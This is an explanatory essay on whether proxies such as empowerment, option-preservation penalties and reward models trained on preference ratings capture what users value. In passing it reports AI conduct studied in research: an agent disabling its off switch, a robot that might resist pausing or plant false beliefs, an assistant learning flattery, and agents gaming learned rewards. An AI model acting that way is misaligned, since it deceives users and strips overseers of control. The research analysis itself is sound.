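*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers for a different reason, arguing that restricting every choice would reduce performance too much. In the table, moving from the top 1% to the top 20% loses about half the gain the agent would achieve if the correlation held. That loss is worth accepting if the omitted attributes could matter a great deal, so a designer needs at least a rough idea of how bad they could get.

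## Can keeping a user's options open stand in for knowing the user's values?

A designer who doesn't know what a surrogate leaves out could have the agent protect the user's ability to bring about whatever they turn out to want. People with very different values all have some use for money, free time and unlocked doors. If this ability were a sufficient feature, an agent could serve its users well without learning what they value.

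### Measuring options in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the input and a later state of the world as the output. Write A for a sequence of actions and S for the state that follows:

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state when the person's actions are unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference, called mutual information, is large when different actions lead to different states and each action has a predictable result. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what they are likely to do.

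If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place.

| Open doors | Places the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 2 | 1 bit |
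| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

Unreliable actions add less to empowerment. Suppose only door B is open, and it jams half the time. The mutual information is then highest if the person tries the door 40% of the time. They get through 20% of the time, so H(S) is 0.72 bits, H(S | A) is 0.4 bits, and empowerment is 0.32 bits instead of the 1 bit a reliable door would give.

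### Assistants that don't infer the goal

Du and colleagues add a weighted term for the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. In one of their simulations, heavy blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. They compared this assistant with others that infer the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
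|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal works best when the list of candidates is short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushes a block onto the real goal. The person then waits beside the block, so the assistant gets no further evidence of its mistake.

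They also had 20 people play a spacecraft-landing game with an automated copilot. Adding a rough estimate of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 instead of 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

Empowerment is hard to compute in larger worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about the future. Their system learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action. The assistant's reward is

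log P(future state | situation, action) − log P(future state | situation)

With base-2 logarithms, the assistant earns one bit if knowing the action doubles the probability of the state that follows. The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
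|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method won in every kitchen, while the older one did worse than acting at random.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code is, then trains the assistant to write only the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of 0.81, but adding the third lowers it to 0.41, so the assistant learns to stop after two and let the programmer decide what comes next.

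In a user study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With simulated programmers, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over ordinary training on examples. These results are good evidence that an assistant should stop when it reaches a real decision, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a general goal. The method measures only how predictable the text is, and connecting that to empowerment requires further assumptions.

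### When are more options better?

The case for giving a person more options is strongest when they give up nothing to get them. Opening door C as well as door B lets the person reach every place they already could, plus another. If having extra options is no burden and the person chooses well, this can't make them worse off, whatever they value. Maximising empowerment is therefore safe when one action leaves open every option that any other action would.

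An agent usually has to close some options to open others. Counting options can still work on average if the agent knows nothing about which outcomes the user prefers. Suppose the worth of each outcome is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of two outcomes is then worth 0.56 on average, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54.

Over this range of possible values, the number of options meets two of the three definitions of sufficiency. It screens off the agent's action, because once the number is known, which action produced it makes no difference to expected utility. It is also decision-sufficient, because the action that leaves the most options has the highest expected utility. It does not meet the third definition, determination, because two people with equally many options can end up with very different utilities. The first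 two results require that the outcome of every option is certain, that the person picks the best option, and that the range of possible values favours no outcome over another. They also concern an average over that range, so they may not hold for a particular user who wants one specific thing.

If results are uncertain, the guarantees are weaker. Myers and colleagues assume that possible rewards are spread evenly over states, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that the person is more likely to choose better actions, with reliability β. They prove that, over a long enough horizon,

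average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar minimum for a person who chooses among ready-made skills, when there are separate states and each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. But the paper also describes a case where raising the minimum doesn't raise the average. Suppose, for example, that in one room a person can reliably go to either of two places. In another room, they can aim for any of three places but reach the one they chose only 88% of the time, and otherwise end up in one of the other two.

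| Room | Empowerment | Average worth of the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two places, always reached | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three places, reached 88% of the time | 0.94 bits | 0.69 |

An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the first room, although the person would do better on average in the second. So empowerment is not decision-sufficient when results are uncertain, even with an evenly spread range of values.

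Ji and colleagues also prove that when states vary continuously, someone can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. A thermostat with 1,024 settings between 20.0°C and 20.1°C provides 10 bits of empowerment, while one with only two settings, 15°C and 22°C, provides 1 bit. Most people would prefer the second. The same failure can occur with discrete states if people are likely to care about some states more than others, as they nearly always are.

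### Counting goals instead of states

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can either make the goals reachable or unlock a board of seven switches that serve none of them. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or none on each move, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four goals on one of the three moves, or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore unlocks the switches.

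The measures disagree in less contrived cases too. In simulated random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the rank correlation between empowerment and a measure of goal attainment averaged only 0.58. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions do. If someone rewired a lift so that every button led to the wrong floor, the mutual information between button and floor would stay the same.

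Heitzig had already proposed an alternative. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the goals they could attain. For each possible goal *g*, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Squaring favours reliability, so four goals that the person could each attain half the time count the same as one certain goal. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.) In the example with the switches, the person has 2 bits of power if the assistant makes the goals reachable and none of the four if it doesn't, so the assistant chooses correctly.

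This measure can also allow for human error. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes with longer menus. If people choose by the same noisy-choice model, with β = 3, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an ideal menu of about 19 options.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a goal. From a board with every switch off, a person can make 64 different patterns in three moves. If each pattern counted as a goal, the board would provide 6 bits of power and rank first again. Deciding that switch patterns don't matter requires some knowledge of what people value, although this may be knowledge about people in general and not about one user. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could also give more weight to goals that the person seems to have. That would probably make the robot more useful, but it would again have to infer the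 person's goals, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Preserving options can also serve as a limit on an agent that has some other goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent maximises

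task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but pushing a crate into a corner would reduce the second score to 2. The penalty is then λ × 6/24, or a quarter of λ, and the agent may prefer a longer route around the crate.

The auxiliary goals needn't include anything the user wants. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent able to achieve one goal can usually achieve others, so an agent that protects some abilities will also protect the one that matters. Breaking a factory's machines, for instance, interferes with almost anything one might want to do there. They tested this in five small grid worlds with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. The full method passed every test, while an ordinary agent failed three. As few as five random goals were enough to avoid side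 effects. But these worlds had few objects, so almost any goal would have involved the one at risk. Random goals may be much less informative in a world with millions of objects.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent does not benefit from disabling its off switch. In a version that penalised only losses, the agent did disable it. The designer must also choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ during use that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

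However, the method protects the agent's options, which may differ from the user's. For example, a robot's noise could give its user a headache without reducing the robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

### When the user wants fewer options

Many of the things people want use up options. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket gives up every other flight, and an assistant that kept those flights available for as long as possible would never book anything. Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight in the landing game, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a spacecraft that has landed can't go anywhere else. Similarly, Turner and colleagues' agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1, because finishing would end its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

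A designer can avoid this by giving options less weight, as both groups did. But the right weight depends on how much the user values flexibility compared with results. Myers and colleagues raise the harder case of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have far fewer holiday options, yet nobody would want an assistant to hinder them.

Heitzig and Potham answer that having a child, or a booked ticket, is one of the goals a person might have. If the robot never carried out such a decision, the person could not attain that goal, so it eventually obeys. It may first ask for confirmation, because the order could be a mistake and waiting preserves the person's other options. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount for delay is 1% per step, the robot asks once. It will also make binding promises about its actions so that people can plan around it.

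This deals well with mistaken orders, but less convincingly with people who want to limit their own future choices, such as a recovering alcoholic who stays out of bars. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold the means of self-harm if it predicts that the person would probably use them, because the harm would reduce the person's later power. The robot would then be acting on its forecast of the person's later power, which would match the person's own reasons for staying away only by luck.

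### Other people's options

An assistant can also increase its user's options by reducing someone else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might reserve all the good meeting rooms. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 400 randomly generated grids that contained a user and a bystander. In 27% to 56% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment with an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment than with one that acted at random. In some cases the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

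Assistants that inferred the user's goal did more harm, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of grids. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. So the harm comes from serving only one person, and knowing that person's goal doesn't prevent it.

The researchers then trained assistants to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A simple sum can also justify taking everything from one person if another gains enough. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least:

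group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person)

Two people with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. If the robot took away one person's only bit and raised the other person to 10 bits, their total would go from 2 to 10, but group power would fall slightly below 0. It would stay below 0 however many bits the second person gained.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might do things people would object to. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help, and it might even refuse to be paused. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them cooperate and so achieve more of their goals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts acting on distorted beliefs as a form of disempowerment, so by that standard the robot would be disempowering people in order to raise their measured power.

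## Do people's ratings of AI answers reveal features that capture what they value?

An agent that protects people's options needs to know little about what they want. Companies that train chatbots instead collect people's opinions on a huge scale, usually by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer.

A reward model is a surrogate learned from these ratings. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the standard version the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

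1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

This is Jeon and colleagues' model of choice with two options and β = 1. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

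A reward model's score for an answer is usually a weighted sum of features, like the reward in Abbeel and Ng's work on matching demonstrations, but its features are thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. These numbers have no labels, so the company can't easily tell which qualities its raters have trained the model to score highly.

### Turning ratings into readable features

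Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find out:

1. Turn both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from only a few features. Theirs had 32 features and used about four per pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference in words. Discard the feature if the description doesn't predict where it appears in other pairs.
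4. Estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

The resulting features include "uses emojis" and "answers directly without clarifying questions". Only the last step uses the ratings. The earlier steps find the ways the answers differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, for example, the ratings can't show whether people want religious answers, however many ratings there are. In one dataset, PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In another, Community Alignment, a single model wrote answers meant to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

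Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predict ratings in seven datasets, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model that could use the full text averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. When raters had explained a choice, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

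A short list of features therefore captures most of what a reward model can predict about these ratings. But the features that raters prefer differ between datasets. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Some of these differences may come from the situation rather than the people, since the same person could enjoy a joke on Reddit and resent one from an assistant.

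Many of the refusals that LMArena users voted against were proper refusals of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the ratings of 1,000 such pairs of answers and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The researchers used the features to find which ratings to change, but their decision that the model shouldn't learn what these raters preferred could not have come from the ratings themselves.

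### Shared features, individual weights

Raters differ even within one dataset. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each rater a personal weight for this one feature, learned from up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions by only 1.1% at most, but a developer can use the method to personalise formatting without also making answers echo each user's politics.

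Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, personalise every weight. They assume that person *h* scores answer *y* to prompt *x* by

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where everyone shares the features, φ, and each person has their own weights, w_h. A developer first learns the features from many raters, keeping track of who gave which rating. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned.

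To test this, they simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With 10 ratings from a new rater, the method predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 ratings in a prompt, did no better than chance. Giving each rater personal weights also didn't help when the features came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters. Nothing in that training favours keeping a feature that half the raters like and half dislike, because their preferences cancel out.

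Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's error on new people can exceed its error on the training data. With a fixed number of raters, part of this gap can remain however many ratings each of them gives. For a fixed total number of ratings, the limit is lowest when as many people as possible give one rating each. But one rating provides little information about a person's weights, so a developer who wants to learn shared features has to compromise between the number of raters and the number of ratings from each.

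Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use a written description of a person's values instead of weights. One language model writes the description from some of the person's ratings, and a second uses it to predict their other ratings. They measure how much information the description provides by how much it improves these predictions. Suppose the second model typically gives the person's actual answer a probability of 50% with no information about them, 60% with the description, and 64% with the original ratings. The description then provides log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits per question and the ratings provide 0.36 bits, so the description keeps 74% of the information in the ratings.

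In the four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of what a model could learn from a person's ratings. They were also more informative than demographic details in four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong predictor. But what a model could learn from a person's ratings may be a small part of what the person values.

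*From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from the reasons people give for their choices. Language models condense these reasons into a few named dimensions, which limit what the preference model can learn. This approach may uncover dimensions that automated methods like the sparse autoencoder miss.

### Features that only accompany a value

A feature can predict ratings well even if the raters don't care about it. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The raters probably weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned "sustainability is bad" would predict these ratings correctly, but it would also mark down a good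 answer to someone who had asked about sustainable travel.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models attribute a person's choices to a value or to a surface feature when the two always occur together. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and by coincidence all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or that they want family doctors, and the difference would only matter once the patient needed a specialist.

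Each test shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which the same value always comes with the same surface feature. It then asks which option the user would choose when the two come apart:

| | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | Avoids harm, formal language (always chosen) | Promotes justice, informal language |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

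Nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families followed the value 30% of the time on average. Their rates ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% that guessing would give. Extra examples made no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The benchmark measures which explanation the models prefer when the earlier choices fit both perfectly. A user might really care more about formal language, so the models weren't necessarily wrong 70% of the time. The benchmark also tests what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn in training, and newer models have since replaced all nine. Still, these limits don't easily explain the low rate after explicit instructions. The models could recognise the values when the researchers named them, so the difficulty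 seems to be in working out which value explains a pattern of choices.

The assistant needs a choice that separates the two explanations, or other evidence about the user's reasons, because more ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for such evidence in several days of a person's computer activity. Their system groups observations that recur or conflict and infers a motive. It might infer that a student who has a chatbot do their homework wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. On a scale from −3 to 3, these inferences scored higher than an earlier system's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a trial with 12 people, an assistant that used the inferences was better at addressing underlying needs and no less useful in the short term.

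### Ratings from a mixture of people

Most preference datasets combine ratings from many people without recording who gave each rating. Suppose a chatbot can give either a plain answer or a joke. The table shows two possible groups of raters, who choose by the standard formula.

| Raters | Value of the joke minus value of the plain answer | Share choosing the joke | Average difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
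| All alike | +0.48 for everyone | 62% | +0.48 |
| Mixed | +2 for 70% of people, −6 for the other 30% | 62% | −0.40 |

The anonymous ratings look the same in both cases, but the joke is better on average for the first group and worse for the second. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this is a general problem. If there are at least two types of user and at least two possible answers, no method can learn from anonymous ratings how the answers rank by average reward. (Averaging assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel. Shirali and colleagues consider it the natural choice, but say that how to combine people's rewards is ultimately a social and policy question.)

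Recording which ratings came from the same person helps. If everyone in the example rated the same pair twice, with independent errors, 38% of the first group would choose the joke both times, compared with 54% of the mixed group. Shirali and colleagues use this difference, which reflects how much people vary, to partly correct the training. Correcting it fully requires more data, such as a rating of every pair from every type of user.

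Without a correction, standard training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, which can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

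The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so standard training ranks it first. The ranking can also depend on which answers the company chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards behind 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that, for 20% of the questions, comparing some options more often than others could change the ranking, even with unlimited data.

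Pooled ratings can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), two-thirds of choices favour answer 1 over answer 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1, so no way of scoring the answers can fit all three results.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers, and the other comes from forcing inconsistent preferences into one score. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In the example, the error comes from missing information if the features can't tell answer 1 from answer 3, and from using a single score if they distinguish all three answers. The total error is the same in both cases, because the reward model can do no better than give all three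 answers the same score.

In experiments with jokes, sushi and simulated raters, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions. But a reward model can always ignore extra features, so any increase in error beyond that number must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. The circle justifies giving different people different scores, but not discarding information.

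### Means mistaken for ends

A rating from one person with clear goals can also mislead. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, but her choice doesn't show why. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy.

To show how much this can matter, the paper describes a world with three states: an ordinary state, a means and a goal. From the ordinary state, the agent can try to reach the means, but rarely succeeds. From the means, it can either stay there or go on to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state. Suppose each attempt to reach the means succeeds 1% of the time, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means some credit for leading to the goal:

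| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 5 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 |
| Average per step if the agent keeps going to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Average per step if the agent stays at the means | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay at the means forever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the means hard enough to reach again. The error is in how the learned reward scores the three states, since the features distinguish them perfectly.

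Standard reward learning can easily produce this error. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour will probably consider what each clip is leading to. The usual formula assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip, so it counts expected later reward as reward earned in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward equals the total future reward they anticipate, plus a constant. Unlike the terms in potential shaping, this anticipated reward doesn't cancel out, so the agent can collect it repeatedly.

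The paper cites an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People's feedback had trained its reward model to give high reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extend the time. An AI that had learned to value these short exercises might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

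### Are human values low-dimensional?

Some AI alignment researchers argue that human values vary along only a few dimensions, which would make them much easier to learn. Under Abbeel and Ng's formula, going from 1,000 features to 10 reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 180. Others assume that values vary along few dimensions without arguing for it. For example, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes that each user's preferences lie on a low-dimensional surface within a larger space.

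There is some evidence that people's ratings of AI answers reveal features that capture what they value. Movva and colleagues found that allowing more than 32 features barely improved predictions. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers and looked for the directions in which these differences vary most. The top direction predicted preferences about as well overall as a fully trained score. Supporters also point to experiments in which training a language model to write bad code makes it behave badly in general, apparently by changing only a few internal directions.

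However, a single direction inside a language model can represent something very complicated. Barreto and colleagues' method needed only 10 to 30 ratings from a new user because it had already learned its features from about 60,000 rated pairs, starting from a language model trained on far more text. Values may be simple to specify if the features are already known, but an agent that also has to learn the features doesn't have that advantage.

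The number of dimensions also depends on the questions. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups, they kept 60% of the usable information in ratings of toxic chatbot conversations and 51% in a survey of political opinions. The same method worked much less well for hate speech and for a large collection of moral judgements. If the two answers being compared never differ on an attribute, that attribute doesn't add a dimension, however much people care about it.

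Predicting most ratings is also a weak test of whether the features miss anything important. For Luo and colleagues' smaller model, the trained score picked the funnier answer 69% of the time, while another direction picked it 96% of the time. They chose that direction as the best of 100 after seeing the results, so part of the gap may be luck. High accuracy can also hide rare errors that an agent will seek out, as in the railway example.

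To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how much people lose when an agent chooses for them using only *k* features. They could let the agent pick its highest-scoring option from a large set, including kinds of options absent from the training data. After time to reflect, the same people would compare that pick with the best option anyone could find, and would repeat some comparisons to show how consistent they are. Values would be low-dimensional in the sense that matters for a surrogate if the loss became negligible at a small *k* and stayed negligible as the researchers added new kinds of options, but not if each new kind required more features.

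Barreto and colleagues ran part of this test, but only on simulated people, each of whom cared about exactly 13 things. Their method picked the best of up to 40 new answers for each person, and its picks beat those of an ordinary reward model more often as the number of answers grew.

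## Does a surrogate stay valid as the user changes and the agent adapts?

Even if a surrogate passed such a test, it would have been tested with particular people, options and agents, all of which change. A valid surrogate can become invalid in three ways.

New actions may become available, as when the airline added flight C. Developers can at least anticipate this, because they usually know when they have given an assistant a new tool or connected it to another airline.

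The user's values may also change. A traveller who gets a pay rise may care less about price. The same features are then still enough, but the score needs new weights. If the traveller hurts their back and starts to mind narrow seats, the assistant needs a new feature. These changes last, unlike momentary shifts in how salient each feature is, and the assistant may not be told about them.

Finally, the agent may change the link between the feature and the value. Suppose people show an assistant their business plans and then rate its replies. The benefit is how much a reply improves the plan, but flattery also raises the rating:

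satisfaction = benefit + 2 × flattery

| Reply | Benefit | Flattery | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Very flattering | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mildly flattering | 2 | 2 | 6 |

As long as the assistant never flatters anyone, a developer who compares satisfaction with benefit will find that they match perfectly. If the developer then trains the assistant to raise satisfaction, it will learn to give very flattering replies. Satisfaction rises from 6 to 9 and benefit falls from 6 to 3, even though the assistant has no new tools and its users want the same things as before. This violates comparability, the condition that the same early signal goes with the same average outcome in old and new data.

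Refitting the score would help at first. In new records, a 9 would go with a benefit of only 3, so the developer could score a 9 below a 6. But the mildly flattering reply gets a 6, just as the careful reply does, even though it benefits the user no more than the careless one. A score based on satisfaction alone can't separate the flattering reply from the careful one, so the developer would need another feature, such as a measure of flattery.

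### A recommender that learns the user's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this kind of decline before chatbots were widely used. Their recommender picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and another five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on that user. If *d* is the video's distance from the user's preferences and *t* is its distance from the user's weaknesses, then

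probability of watching to the end = exp(−d² − t²)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100d²

The alternative to watching is worth 0, so a video with d² above 0.1 wastes the user's time. For example, a video with d² = 0 and t² = 0.8 is worth 10 to the user, who has a 45% chance of finishing it. A video with d² = 0.15 and t² = 0.1 is worth −5, but the recommender ranks it higher because the user has a 78% chance of finishing it.

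On average over 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew both their preferences and weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos and gave them a daily value of about −2.4. One that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish 46%, but gave them a daily value of about +3. A third knew only the preferences at first and learned the weaknesses from what users watched. As it learned, users finished more of its videos but got less value, even though its goal stayed the same.

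The size of the harm depends on what we assume users could otherwise do with their time. If watching were worth about 17 points more, perhaps because users had nothing better to do, the first two recommenders would serve them equally well.

### Can users steer the algorithm?

Users adapt too. Someone who knows that an app learns from their choices may skip things they would enjoy, to avoid being shown more like them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth doing. In the model, deliberate thinking ("system 2") determines whether a user starts on an item, and impulse ("system 1") determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises the time they spend.

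In one of Shirali's examples, a person at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this listener plays calm music for 20 minutes at a time and it is worth 10 units to them, while they play the singer for 30 minutes and that is worth 9. Most other users really prefer the singer, so the app plays the singer first.

If the listener accepts, the app has no reason to change. If they refuse, the app can infer that they are not like the majority and switch to calm music. Refusing costs them 9 units now and gains them 1 unit on every later occasion. Let γ be how much they value the next occasion relative to this one. Refusing is worthwhile if

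γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) > 9

which requires γ to be above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to satisfy

horizon > value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Here the required horizon is 10/(10 − 9), or 10 occasions. A listener with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer and loses 1 unit every time. The required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when the listener loses least by accepting the singer.

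The condition applies only when people like this listener are rare. If there are enough of them, and the app correctly predicts that they would often refuse the singer, it will play calm music from the start.

Now suppose the app adds a "not interested" button that takes 0.5 units of effort to press. Pressing it identifies the listener, so they can now accept the singer sometimes, as long as they do so less than two-thirds of the time. At two-thirds, the singer would bring the app the same average listening time as calm music (30 × 2/3 = 20 minutes). On the first occasion the listener now gets almost 9 × 2/3 − 0.5 = 5.5 units instead of nothing, so the horizon they need falls to (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 9) = 4.5 occasions.

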